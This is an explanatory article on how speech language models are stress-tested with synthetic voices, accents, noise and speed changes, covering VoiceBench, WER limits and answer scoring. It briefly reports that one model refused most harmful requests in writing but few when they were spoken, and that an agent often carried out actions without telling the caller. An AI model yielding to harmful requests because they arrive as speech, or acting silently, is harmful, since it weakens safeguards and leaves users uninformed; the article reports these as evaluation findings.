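# Stress-testing speech language models with synthetic voices, accents, noise and distance

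## What speech language models are and why they are tested with artificial speech

A speech language model is a language model that takes spoken input and answers it in text or speech. Voice assistants, automated phone agents and the voice modes of chatbots run on such models. Their users have different accents, speak at different speeds, and talk from moving cars or across a kitchen. A model that answers well in a quiet room may do much worse under these conditions. Evaluators therefore stress-test the models, usually by having software read a fixed set of questions aloud in artificial voices, altering the sound in controlled ways, and checking how the answers change.

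AI agents can complete far fewer tasks by voice than in writing. QCon AI's *Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, gives results for τ-voice, a set of 278 tasks for AI agents. GPT-5 completed 85% of them in writing, while leading voice agents completed 31–51% with clean audio and 26–38% with realistic audio. Most of the gap was present even with clean audio, and some of it may be because the voice agents run on weaker language models than GPT-5. A poor score on noisy speech is therefore not by itself evidence that the noise caused it.

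Researchers have not settled on a name for these systems. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* that researchers use "spoken language model" for several kinds of model, including some that only learn to continue a stretch of speech. Stress tests mostly concern systems that answer questions, which come in two designs.

### How a spoken question becomes an answer

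A pipeline system divides the work among separate programs. A speech recogniser transcribes the question, a text language model receives only the transcript and writes an answer, and a third program can read the answer aloud. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Recent Advances in Speech Language Models*, list three drawbacks: tone of voice is lost, running the programs one after another takes time, and the recogniser's mistakes pass to the language model. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, gives an example of such a mistake from a multiple-choice test of common sense. The question mentioned a mountie at a subway, but the recogniser wrote "Amante". Without the Canadian clue, the system chose New York City instead of Toronto.

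An end-to-end model processes a recording without first transcribing it. The recording enters as a long series of samples, often 16,000 per second. In the general scheme described by Arora and colleagues, a speech encoder condenses these samples into a much shorter sequence of numerical features. An adapter then converts the features into the format that the language model uses for text, and the language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) describes the adapter as turning low-level phonetic and acoustic information into something more text-like. This process can in principle preserve tone of voice. But developers usually train the encoder separately and then leave it unchanged, so if it never learned to distinguish speech from traffic noise, the rest of the model has to work with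 features that may not separate the two.

End-to-end models also mishear words. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) compared the two designs on spoken commands, with noise at about a third of the power of the speech. The end-to-end model could often recover what the user wanted even when the recogniser's transcript was badly corrupted. It also returned "rock" when the user had said "rap", a detail that a pipeline can get right if its transcript is correct. These are chosen examples, so they show that both kinds of error happen but not how often.

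Either design can also recognise every word correctly and still answer wrongly. Billa paired Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, with the same language model that sits inside Ultravox, an end-to-end model, to separate the effect of the design from that of the language model. Both systems sorted news stories by topic. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong label 96% of the time, and 81% of their joint errors came despite a correct transcription, which makes those errors failures of reasoning. To exclude such failures, an evaluator needs a clean baseline, meaning the same questions without added variation.

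Most direct comparisons find that pipelines cope better with bad sound than end-to-end models. In *VoiceBench*, a large test of voice assistants, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2024) found that a simple pipeline held up better under noise and distortion than the end-to-end models, and Billa found the same with background babble. *Hearing to Translate* (2025) reports that pipelines have again beaten direct models in recent speech-translation campaigns. Several of the losing models in VoiceBench also contained Whisper's encoder, so a better encoder cannot fully explain the pipeline's advantage. Chen and colleagues suggest that transcription removes some of the noise before the input reaches the language model. In theory, though, end-to-end models should cope better because they have no transcript to get wrong. *GSLM2* (2026) provides some support for this, finding that a text model did substantially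 worse on two of three language tests when it read a recogniser's output instead of the true text.

Both designs are in commercial use. Of the eleven voice agents in *VAmoS Bench* (2026), four were end-to-end speech models, and most of the others were pipelines of separate components. Choosing between the designs often means weighing speed against control. *Conversation Coach* (2026) found that, in a program for rehearsing difficult workplace conversations, the pipeline took longer to start speaking but kept to its assigned role better.

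### Making and measuring the test speech

Text-to-speech (TTS) software reads text aloud in an artificial voice. Voice cloning is TTS that imitates a particular speaker from a short recording. With a few seconds of a 70-year-old's speech, for example, an evaluator can produce a thousand spoken questions in that voice. Voice conversion changes the voice or accent of an existing recording but keeps the words. A condition is one version of the test audio, such as "10 dB noise".

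The 10 dB in that label is a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the speech relative to the power of the noise:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the speech has a hundred times the power of the noise. At 10 dB it has ten times the power, and at 0 dB the two are equal. Far-field speech reaches the microphone from so far away that reflections from walls and furniture are about as strong as the sound arriving straight from the speaker's mouth, or stronger.

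Word error rate (WER) measures the quality of a transcript. Lau, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Speech Test Cases with Text-to-Speech?*, give the standard formula:

WER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions) / words in the correct transcript

If a recogniser turns "What's the placebo phenomenon?" into "What's the gazebo phenomenon?", it has substituted one word in four, and the WER is 25%. WER is a rough guide to whether users get what they asked for, because it counts a missing "the" the same as a missing "not". *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tested recognisers on British-accented speech to financial voice assistants and found that higher WER correlated strongly with lower task success across the recognisers (−0.93). For Scottish speakers the correlation was only −0.29, largely because one recogniser's WER was much higher for them.

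### Changing one property at a time

Suppose an evaluator has a clean recording of an artificial voice asking about the placebo phenomenon, and adds noise at 10 dB to a copy. The words, voice and timing are identical in both. If the model answers the clean recording well and the noisy copy badly, and this happens over several hundred questions, the evaluator can attribute the difference to the noise.

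Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. For speech recognisers, the basic assumption, according to *CrossASR++* (Asyrofi, Yang and Lo, 2021), is that a subtle disturbance to the audio should not change the transcript. A speech language model needs a looser rule because it may word a good answer differently each time, so the evaluator compares the answers' scores, not their wording.

Keeping everything else equal takes some care. Echo, for example, makes a clip longer and can change its loudness, so *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) cuts each altered clip to the exact length of the original and rescales it to the same average energy. Accent is harder to isolate. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, changes its simulated callers' accents by switching to a different artificial voice, which is a common approach. Comparing one Indian-accented voice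 with one American-accented voice then compares two speakers as well as two accents, so the evaluator needs several voices for each accent to separate the effect of accent from that of the speaker.

People must also still be able to understand the altered speech, because a model's failure on audio nobody could follow is not a weakness worth reporting. *ASTER* (2023) tests recognisers on simulated stuttering and flags a case when the meaning of the transcript differs too much from that of the original text. About 31% of the failures it flagged were false positives. *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) likewise does not treat a changed transcript alone as enough to show a failure, and it has people rate the audio quality.

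Recording people instead of using artificial speech is expensive, because someone has to find the speakers, record them and check every transcript. VoiceBench includes some human speech, part of it from paid online workers, but Chen and colleagues call recording all the instructions "prohibitively expensive" and used TTS for most of them. Speakers also have to consent to having their recordings stored and shared, since their voices can identify them.

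Even with a bigger budget, testing with real speakers would be difficult because people differ in many ways at once. A model might answer 80% of questions from speakers in Ohio and 70% from speakers in Manila. But the Manila group may also talk faster, be younger, and use cheaper phones on noisier streets, and the two percentages are not enough to separate these causes from accent. Existing collections of noisy speech have the same problem. *Speech Robust Bench* (2024) observes that the noise in them is "not controlled or even known", and so adds its own noise to clean speech. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026), which clones voices from real noisy and echoing recordings, notes that these have no clean counterparts, so there is no baseline for measuring a drop in performance. With an artificial voice, testers can generate the same sentence at five speeds to measure the effect of speed. But artificial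 speech also produces some false alarms. Lau and colleagues found failures that disappeared when a person said the same words.

### From recogniser errors to voice assistants

Researchers first applied this approach to speech recognisers. *DeepCruiser* (2018) altered the volume, speed or clarity of existing recordings, each at most once so that the words stayed recognisable. It still needed recordings with transcripts. *CrossASR* (Asyrofi, Thung and colleagues, 2020) removed that requirement. It took 20,000 English sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, converted them to speech with TTS and ran the audio through four recognisers. The original sentences served as the correct transcripts. When one recogniser got a sentence wrong and another got it right, the program recorded a failure. When all four got it wrong, it set the case aside, because the artificial voice might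 have been at fault. With Google's TTS it recorded 13,572 failures. The researchers checked a random sample of the failures by hand and judged 96.96% of them genuine, meaning that a person could understand the audio.

The first voice assistants built on language models were tested much less thoroughly. Chen and colleagues note that LLaMA-Omni's developers used only 199 synthetic questions and that Moshi's used only clean synthetic speech. VoiceBench, published as a preprint in October 2024 and in a journal in April 2026, added controlled variation in the speaker (age, accent, pitch, speed), the surroundings (noise, echo, distortion) and the content (mispronunciations, false starts, self-corrections). More recent tests simulate whole phone calls. In *EVA-Bench*, an artificial caller can have any of four accents and any of eight backgrounds, including an airport gate, a crying baby and loud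 construction, with the noise at 15 dB by default.

### Three claims a test can support

People use results of this kind to claim quite different things, and each of the following claims needs stronger evidence than the one before.

The most modest claim is that a model has a certain weakness, for example that it answers worse when people talk fast. To support this claim, an evaluator needs matched audio, a drop in performance too large to be chance, and a listener who confirms that the words are still clear. The test set does not have to represent the model's users. A few hundred questions in several artificial voices may be enough, preferably with a person reading some of the failed questions aloud to catch false alarms.

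Claiming that one model is more robust than another also requires showing that the ranking does not depend on how the evaluator built the test. Asyrofi and colleagues proposed that failure counts from the testing tool CrossASR could gauge the relative reliability of recognisers, but the ranking changed between their 2020 and 2021 studies. In 2020, wav2letter++ had the fewest failures, with 2,202 against 2,539 for DeepSpeech2 and 4,036 for DeepSpeech. In 2021, they ran an improved version of the tool with a different artificial voice and a different way of picking sentences, and wav2letter++ had 420 failures, more than DeepSpeech2 (217) or DeepSpeech (319). Only the fourth recogniser, wit, kept its place, with the most failures both times.

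Noise can also reverse a ranking. Billa found that Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, was 2.0 percentage points ahead of a Whisper pipeline at judging whether a text was positive or negative when the speech was clean, but 5.6 points behind at 0 dB. Evaluators therefore have to state the conditions a ranking covers, and the ranking should also hold when they change the TTS system.

The hardest claim to support is that a model will fail at a certain rate in use. The test then has to include voices, rooms, microphones and requests in roughly the same proportions as in real use, and the artificial speech has to be about as hard to understand as users' speech. The proportions alone can change the measured rate substantially. In *Mind the Accent Gap*, the average WER was 6.0% on clean speech and 28.6% when several disturbances were combined. At those rates, a service would have a WER of about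 8% if a tenth of the words reaching it came through under the combined condition and the rest were clean, and about 17% if half did.

Tools that search for errors are even less suited to estimating a failure rate. CrossASR trains a classifier to pick the sentences a recogniser is most likely to get wrong, so the failure rate among the sentences it picks first is high by design. A rate measured on easier audio may not hold either. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) cautions that a recogniser with good scores on clean recordings may still do badly when speakers have an accent, are upset, or talk over background noise. Stating a failure rate requires real recordings from the intended users, at least enough to check the rate measured on synthetic speech.

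## Choosing the tasks, the score and the clean baseline

Before adding any noise, an evaluator has to choose the questions, have them spoken, decide how to score the answers and measure how well the model does on clean speech. Chen and colleagues took all these steps when they built VoiceBench, which contains 6,783 spoken instructions in eight tasks. Six of the tasks come from text tests of language models, and the other two, CommonEval and SD-QA, come from collections of recorded speech.

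| Task | Content | Items | Speech | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval | Open questions | 636 | Google TTS | Automatic judge, 1 to 5 |
| CommonEval | Open questions | 200 | People | Automatic judge, 1 to 5 |
| SD-QA | Factual questions | 553 | People | Match with a reference answer |
| OBQA | Multiple-choice science | 455 | Google TTS | Correct option |
| MMSU | Multiple-choice academic subjects | 3,074 | Google TTS | Correct option |
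| BBH | Short reasoning puzzles | 1,000 | People | Correct answer |
| IFEval | Requests for a set format | 345 | Google TTS | Fixed rules |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 520 | Google TTS | Share refused |

The overall score is the plain average of the eight task scores, so one CommonEval question counts about fifteen times as much as one MMSU question. DiVA, an end-to-end model, scores 55 out of 100 by this method but would score about 44 if every question counted equally, because it does badly on MMSU.

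### Making a text test speakable

Many items in a text test make no sense when read aloud. For VoiceBench, three experts removed instructions unsuited to speech, such as a request to summarise the page at a long web address, or one that spelled out a template with rows of asterisks. Chen and colleagues also dropped mathematics, coding and any formatting request of 50 words or more. They kept some requests whose answers would be hard to say aloud, including one for a nappy advertisement in JSON, a data format for software. These work because VoiceBench scores written answers, but an evaluator who scores spoken answers would have to remove them too.

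SD-QA originally included questions whose answers change over time, such as "How many people live in Dallas?", which a model can't reliably answer from memory. Chen and colleagues kept only the questions that at least one of three leading models of the time (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) answered correctly. This is a sensible filter for a stress test, because a question that a model already gets wrong can't reveal the harm done by noise. The filter probably favours GPT-4o slightly, because two of the systems they later tested use that model.

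Questions can also be too hard for the models under test. MMSU has four options per question, so guessing earns about 25%. Three end-to-end models, DiVA, LLaMA-Omni and VITA, scored between 25.7% and 25.9% on it with clean speech. Adding noise could hardly lower these scores, so an evaluator who looked only at the drop would conclude that the three models were extremely robust. For most of their tests of voice and noise, Chen and colleagues used 199 easier questions from AlpacaEval, on which the models' clean scores were high enough to fall.

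The next step is to rewrite the text so that TTS software can read it. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o turn numbers, dates, units, abbreviations and symbols into words, so that "$5" would become "five dollars". They then generated the speech with Google's TTS, which they chose for its quality and because the assistants they tested had not been trained on its output. Finally, they checked the recordings by hand and revised the text where necessary.

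They limited each recording to 30 seconds because several assistants could not process longer ones. Such a limit can distort the results of a stress test. MMSU questions last 23.6 seconds on average, so one of average length would last about 31 seconds at three-quarters speed, and a model that cut off the end would appear to have trouble with slow speech. The 199 AlpacaEval questions average 5.7 seconds, well under the limit.

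AI companies also turn text tests into speech tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which covers a model that can take and produce speech, describes converting existing text evaluations into audio with TTS systems such as the company's own Voice Engine. This let OpenAI reuse datasets and scoring tools it already had. For its newer voice models, GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini, OpenAI reports results with delegation, meaning the voice model can pass harder work to other OpenAI models, as it does in the product. These results describe the whole system, so any text baseline for them should also allow delegation.

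### The text baseline

A model that answers a spoken question wrongly may have misheard it or may not know the answer. To tell which, the evaluator gives the model the same questions in writing, as Chen and colleagues did for every system that accepted text. All the systems in the table below date from 2024, and "pipeline" means Whisper followed by the named language model.

| System | Text | Speech | Drop |
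| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipeline with GPT-4o | 89.75 | 87.23 | 2.52 |
| Pipeline with Llama 3.1 8B | 81.84 | 76.77 | 5.07 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 63.49 | 55.26 | 8.23 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 41.94 | 33.20 | 8.74 |
| Mini-Omni | 40.58 | 30.20 | 10.38 |
| DiVA | 79.14 | 55.22 | 23.92 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 72.64 | 38.96 | 33.68 |
| VITA | 74.46 | 36.31 | 38.15 |

Mini-Omni and VITA both do badly on spoken questions, but for different reasons. Mini-Omni has a very small language model and does badly on written questions too, so a developer would need to give it a better language model. VITA does reasonably well on written questions but loses half its score when the questions are spoken, so a developer would need to improve how it processes speech. Safety can also depend on the form of the input. LLaMA-Omni refused 98% of harmful requests when they were written but only 11% when the same requests were spoken.

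The text scores also show how speech training affected the language model. LLaMA-Omni contains the same Llama model as the second pipeline, yet it scores nine points lower on written prompts. On requests for a set format, it scores 51%, against 77% for the pipeline. Audio plays no part in this loss, but an evaluator who compared LLaMA-Omni's speech score with the original Llama's text score would wrongly attribute the loss to it.

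The remaining drop can come from a language model failing to use the encoder's features, as well as from the encoder failing to capture the words. DiVA and the Llama pipeline both use Whisper's encoder, but when the MMSU questions are spoken, the pipeline's score falls from 66% to 62%, while DiVA's falls from 63% to the level of guessing. Whisper's features evidently hold enough information to reconstruct most of the words, but DiVA's language model cannot make good use of those features.

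A third condition can show how much of the drop comes from this problem. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) tested six current models on 354 conversations in ten languages, checking whether they remembered earlier details, kept to instructions and followed corrections. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 had the highest score in writing, 64.0%, and the lowest in speech, 32.4%. The researchers then had each model transcribe the user's turns and gave it its own transcripts in place of the audio. Muse Spark's score rose to 58.6%, restoring 26 of the 32 points it had lost, so it must have recognised most of the words. Replacing only the earlier turns restored 20 points, although this replaced more of the audio than replacing the latest turn did. Adding noise to such a model's input would test how well it recognises speech, but its main weakness is in using what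 it has recognised over a long conversation.

Artificial voices do not explain Muse Spark's drop, because it also lost 25 points on the English conversations, which human speakers had recorded. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Omni fell only from 60.9% to 60.2%. Some of the researchers work at Alibaba, so it would be good for an outside group to repeat the comparison.

Other current models also handle clean speech much better than those of 2024. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), Alibaba's technical report, gives VoiceBench scores of 92.9 for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, 92.3 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 91.6 for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, 84.1 for ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite and 79.8 for Muse Spark 1.2. The best end-to-end model in the original study, GPT-4o-Audio, scored 86.1. With the top three only 1.3 points apart, VoiceBench's clean questions are no longer much use for ranking the best models. They can still serve as a baseline, since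 a model that starts at 92 can lose many points under harder conditions.

Whether a text baseline is still necessary depends on the model. *IHBench* (2026), which tests how voice agents recover from interruptions, compares audio with transcripts for fifteen model configurations. The six Gemini configurations did equally well with both, to within two percentage points, but the nine open-weight configurations scored about 8 points higher on task fulfilment with transcripts. An evaluator can't know in advance whether a new model will do as well with audio as with text, and running the questions as text takes little extra work.

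The size of the gap also depends on the tasks. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) compares speech with matched text for four models and finds that all four are less accurate with speech. But most of the overall difference comes from one type of puzzle, Web of Lies, in which the model has to work out who is telling the truth. VoiceBench includes this puzzle among its BBH questions. An evaluator should therefore report the gap for each task separately, because adding or removing one task can change the average a lot.

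A small average gap can also hide failures. Qwen3.8 Omni lost less than one point overall in the multi-turn study, but in speech it met only 88% of the memory requirements it had met in writing. It offset most of these losses by succeeding in speech on items it had failed in writing. Some of these changes are probably chance, since a model may answer the same question differently on a second attempt. Running the text baseline twice would show how many changes to expect from chance alone.

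For a fair comparison, the text must contain the same words as the speech. One conversation in the multi-turn study includes the correction "5 sticks of butter, make that 10, actually stick with 5". The researchers kept such corrections in the written version, because shortening this one to "5 sticks of butter" would have made the text condition easier. Similarly, if GPT-4o has rewritten a question for the TTS software, the text baseline should use the rewritten version.

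When the answer to a question depends on how something sounds, as with tone or emotion, the baseline has to be clean speech rather than text. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* reports that Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34 points higher with speech than with text alone on 2,420 reasoning questions where acoustic cues can matter, though part of this gap came from how the model formatted its answers.

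### Why WER alone misleads

Word error rate (WER) is a poor main score for a system that answers questions. Many evaluators start with it. It is easy to compute, has a long history in speech recognition and doesn't require judging what a good answer is.

Chen and colleagues ran a pipeline on the 199 AlpacaEval questions under many kinds of alteration and compared the WER of each transcript set with the quality of the answers. Answers generally got worse as WER rose, but scores for transcript sets with a WER of around 50% could differ by about 1.5 points on the five-point scale, which is the difference between a mostly right answer and a mostly useless one.

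One reason is that WER gives every word the same weight. Another is that some questions are hard to answer even from a perfect transcript. When a speaker says "What's the nocebo... I mean, the placebo phenomenon?", a recogniser may transcribe every word correctly, but the language model may still explain the nocebo effect. Self-corrections like this lowered LLaMA-Omni's average score by 18% and the pipeline's by 3%.

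An end-to-end model also has no transcript to score. An evaluator can ask it to transcribe the audio, but that is a separate task from responding to it, and the model may be good at only one of them. On a standard set of clean recordings, Qwen2-Audio has a WER of 1.6%, slightly better than Whisper's 1.8%, yet on VoiceBench it scores 21 points below the pipeline that pairs Whisper with Llama. Some models also fail to transcribe when asked, which is why Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *S3-Bench*, could not compute a WER for VocalNet in a test of spoken science questions.

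WER can make a system look better or worse than it is. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash had a WER of 8.4% on the science questions but got 34% of the technical terms wrong. Their pipeline got 44% of the terms wrong but still answered 60% of the questions correctly, more than any of the open end-to-end models. A language model can often guess a garbled term from the rest of the question. Overall WER therefore made both systems look better than they were, but counting only wrong terms would have underrated the pipeline.

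### Capturing exact values

Context helps less with a phone number, because a model can't infer from the rest of the sentence whether a digit was a five or a nine, and software that acts on the number needs every digit. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) measures how often recognisers capture such values exactly. The company Besimple AI built the test, which has 300 recordings of 85 people reading workplace messages. The messages contain 1,482 values, such as email addresses, dosages, file paths and order numbers. Differences in format don't count as errors, so a phone number without hyphens is acceptable, but "500 micrograms" for 500 mg is an error.

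In December 2026 the test joined the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognisers. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 and Nvidia's Parakeet both had a WER near 10% on these recordings, but Whisper captured 87.3% of the values and Parakeet 78.8%. That difference is important to someone choosing a recogniser for a pharmacy's phone line, but the WER does not show it.

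This example is weaker than it looks, though, because WER depends on how the evaluator treats formatting. If the correct transcript says "two one two" and the recogniser writes "212", ordinary WER counts errors where a person would see none. Baumgartner and colleagues use a version of WER that accepts either form, which gives 5.8% for Whisper and 9.3% for Parakeet. So a better-computed WER reflects some of the difference between these two recognisers.

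Across 19 systems, Baumgartner and colleagues found only a weak rank correlation between WER and the share of values captured (−0.28, where −1 would mean that lower WER always went with better capture). The system with the lowest WER, 4.3%, ranked twelfth at capturing values. In an earlier version of the study, which used 12 systems and ordinary WER, the correlation was much stronger (−0.73), so the strength of the relationship depends on which systems are compared and how errors are counted.

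Baumgartner and colleagues also count the recordings in which a system captured every value. The best systems did so in 68.7% of recordings. Across all 19 systems, the share fell from 63.5% in recordings with three values to 41.4% in those with seven or eight, although accuracy on individual values hardly changed. A stress test that scores whole requests will therefore give worse results when requests contain more values, so the number of values should be the same in every condition.

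It is worth including some stress-test questions that depend on a number, a name or an amount, and scoring those details separately. The recordings in VoiceCodeBench are careful dictation, so they don't show how well the systems would do with hurried or noisy speech.

### Scoring answers and completed tasks

Open questions have many good answers, so evaluators usually have another language model judge the responses. In VoiceBench, GPT-4o-mini receives the correct text of the question and the assistant's answer, and scores the answer from 1 (irrelevant or wrong) to 5 (accurate and to the point). Because it receives the question as correct text rather than audio, it can judge the answer against what the user actually asked.

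To check the judge, Chen and colleagues took 50 answers from each of three tasks and had three people rate each one. On the two tasks with five-point scores, the judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the human ratings. On SD-QA, where answers are either right or wrong, the judge matched the human verdict 92% of the time. These are good results, but the researchers picked the answers evenly across the judge's scores, from terrible to excellent, and such a mixed group is easier to rank consistently than answers that are all fairly good. The people also agreed only moderately with one another on AlpacaEval. The check therefore supports trusting large differences in score, but not a difference of 0.1 between two strong models.

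A judge that scores every answer slightly too high does no harm in a stress test, because the error cancels out when the evaluator compares two conditions. Errors that depend on the condition are more serious. Suppose a model responds to a very noisy question with "Sorry, I didn't catch that." This is much better than a confident answer to the wrong question, but under VoiceBench's instructions to the judge, both could get the lowest score because neither addresses the query. With harmful requests, such a reply can instead raise the model's score. VoiceBench counts a refusal when the answer contains a phrase like "Sorry, I cannot...", so a model that says "Sorry, I cannot hear you" may appear to become safer as the noise gets louder. Evaluators should count requests to repeat the question as a separate outcome.

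The human check should cover the noisy conditions as well as the clean one. *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a test of the language models inside pipelines, also recommends hiding from raters which model produced an answer and repeating the check in every language. Evaluators also have to use the same version of the judge throughout. Zhong and Bezzam use a fixed version of an open-weight model for the Open ASR Leaderboard, so anyone can rerun the scoring later.

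When the system is supposed to do something, such as change a booking, the most direct score is whether it did so, as in τ-voice. The evaluator can compare the final booking with the correct one without judging style. But a completed task is not always a good result for the user. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), a test of voice agents that use software tools, found that Gemini Live 3.1 said nothing in 22% of cases, yet had carried out actions in 86% of those silent cases. A caller would not know whether the booking had changed and might well ask again.

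A failed task gets the same completion score whether the agent got one digit wrong or understood nothing. For most stress tests, it makes sense to use task completion or answer quality as the main score, and to use exact values and WER to find out what went wrong.

### Using the same voice software for the baseline

The clean baseline and the altered speech have to come from the same TTS engine. Chen and colleagues had the 199 AlpacaEval questions read by five synthetic voices: a male and a female voice each from CosyVoice and Google, and one voice from MeloTTS. With no added noise or changes to the wording, the average score of six assistants still ranged from 3.45 with CosyVoice's male voice to 3.78 with Google's female voice. For comparison, adding grammatical errors to the questions lowered the average by only 0.10.

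Comparing voices made with different speech software can easily produce a false result. Chen and colleagues used Google for most of their speech, but made the voices of different ages with CosyVoice because it can imitate a speaker from a recording. They could compare the ages with one another because CosyVoice produced all of them. If they had compared an elderly CosyVoice voice with the Google baseline, they might have found a drop of about a quarter of a point and attributed it to age, when the change of software alone was enough to cause it.

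The choice of engine can also change which model looks better. With either Google voice, LLaMA-Omni came second of the six, behind the pipeline. With MeloTTS it came fourth, behind DiVA and Qwen2-Audio as well. The rankings were otherwise fairly stable, with a concordance of 0.83 across the voices (1 would mean identical rankings). Scores on individual questions were much less stable, with an average rank correlation of only 0.58 between voices. A model may fail a question in one voice and do well on it in another, so there is reason to repeat the test with a second engine before publishing a list of failures.

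To test noise, echo or distortion, the evaluator can alter a copy of the clean recording so that nothing else changes. Changes of speaker or accent usually require new speech, and the baseline should then come from the same version of the same speech engine, with the same settings. Human recordings should not serve as the baseline for synthetic speech, because all six assistants in VoiceBench did better on synthetic versions of the CommonEval questions than on the original human recordings.

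### Checking the recordings

TTS software sometimes skips a word, repeats one or mispronounces a name. If nobody notices, the mistake will count against every model in the test. Listening to everything is the safest check, but 6,783 recordings averaging 17 seconds come to almost 33 hours of audio. Most evaluators therefore transcribe the recordings with a speech recogniser and listen only to those whose transcript differs from the text.

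Liu and colleagues describe this process in unusual detail for their science questions. They began with pronunciation, because TTS software tends to get abbreviations wrong. Scientists say the gene name BRCA as a word, roughly "bracka", but spell out many other abbreviations. The researchers looked up doubtful cases in online videos, noted where the term occurred, and replaced the written form with a spelling that the software would pronounce correctly. After generating the speech, they transcribed it with three recognisers, one each for general speech, technical terms and abbreviations. Where a transcript did not match, they generated the recording again. They checked the remaining cases by ear against the videos. Of about 2,200 questions, 1,980 remained, and in a final manual check they judged 99% of the recordings clear and correctly pronounced.

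They needed special recognisers because ordinary ones are unreliable on the words that most need checking. On a separate set of difficult technical terms, Whisper had an error rate of 31%. An evaluator who relied on it would regenerate many good recordings.

Deleting every recording that a recogniser gets wrong is worse, because it makes the test easier. The problem is greatest when the recogniser shares its encoder with a model under test. If Whisper does the checking, it will tend to remove the questions that Whisper-based models would have misheard, and these models will look better than they are. The multi-turn study avoided some of this by using several recognisers and sending unclear cases for further review instead of rejecting them. When a recording was faulty, the researchers generated it again with the same text and voice. If they could not fix a conversation in one language, they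 removed it from all ten, so that every condition still contained the same questions.

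## Changing the pitch, speed, loudness and age of the voice

Once the clean recordings are ready, the evaluator can vary the voice. Many TTS systems have controls for speed, pitch and volume, so the same artificial speaker can read a question faster, higher or more quietly. They usually have no control for age, so evaluators clone speakers whose ages they know, which changes the speaker as well as the age.

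### Setting speed, pitch and loudness

TTS software usually expresses speed as a multiple of the voice's normal rate, which may differ between voices, so it's better to report words per minute. Google's TTS reads the 199 AlpacaEval questions in VoiceBench at about 173 words per minute, so at 1.5 times that speed it would read about 259. An artificial voice at this speed may still pronounce every sound clearly, while a person in a hurry slurs some sounds and drops others, so the test probably understates the difficulty of hurried speech.

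The evaluator can also speed up an existing recording, but simply playing it faster raises the pitch too. *PolySpeech-100* (2026), a test covering more than 100 languages and dialects, plays speech at 0.8 and 1.2 times normal speed, which changes both tempo and pitch. At 1.2 times, the pitch rises by about three semitones, so either the faster tempo or the higher pitch could explain a drop in the score.

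Other software can change tempo and pitch separately, but it has to take the speech apart and rebuild it, which can damage the sound. *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations* (2026) measures this damage by also running recordings through the software with the speed or pitch left at 1.0. These rebuilt recordings make a better baseline than the originals.

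Simulated callers often differ in several ways at once. In *EVA-Bench*, fast callers also interrupt, slow callers leave long silences, and each type has its own voice. This is a reasonable way to imitate an impatient customer, but a drop in the agent's score can't be attributed to speed alone.

If a recording contains noise, lowering the volume makes the noise quieter by the same amount as the speech, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. The test therefore imitates a microphone with its level set too low, and is a poor substitute for a soft-spoken person in a noisy kitchen. At extremely low volumes, a digital recording also loses detail. A 16-bit recording has about 32,768 steps on either side of zero, but after a cut of 60 dB the speech uses only about 33 of them. Some audio software rescales every clip to the same loudness, which undoes the change in volume unless evaluators switch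 it off.

### Scores hold steady, then drop

Chen and colleagues set speed, pitch and volume in Google's TTS and ran the 199 questions at each setting. For age, they had CosyVoice imitate recordings of people aged 20 to 80, one man and one woman in each age group, and averaged the two scores.

The assistants' scores changed little over a range of voice settings and dropped only beyond a threshold. Speed had the largest effect, with clear drops when the speech was very fast. Volume mattered only when it was extremely low. Pitch and age made little difference to most assistants, although VITA did noticeably worse with high-pitched speech.

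Because of these thresholds, testing only one altered setting can mislead. An evaluator who tried only a slightly faster voice might conclude that speed is harmless, while one who tried only a very fast voice might conclude that the model can't cope with quick speakers. It makes sense to start with about five settings, then add more around where the score begins to fall.

DiVA and Qwen2-Audio, which have the same Whisper encoder but different language models, declined in very similar ways. Chen and colleagues infer that the encoder largely determines how well an assistant handles such changes. This is plausible, but VITA, the only assistant in the comparison without a Whisper encoder, also differs from the others in its language model and training. A stronger test would change only the encoder.

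The language model may also contribute to the speed threshold. When someone speaks faster, an end-to-end model gets fewer sets of audio features per word. *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?* (2026) tested a similar change on a text model by stretching and shortening its numerical input. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed above 50% between 0.8 and 2.2 times the normal length, but fell sharply below 0.8. One of the study's speech models receives 4.17 sets of features per second, while the speech averages 3.32 text tokens per second. If the same limit applies, speech about 1.6 times as fast would take that model below it. Models that keep more features per second should tolerate faster speech.

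### Do newer models have the same thresholds?

*VCB Bench* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on Chinese speech recorded by people. It used software to change the speed and volume of existing recordings, and tested age with speech from real children and elderly people. The table shows the change in score, out of 100, compared with ordinary recordings of the same requests.

| Model | Fast speech | Changed volume | Elderly speakers | Children |
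| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4-Voice | −49.1 | −1.2 | −34.2 | +2.1 |
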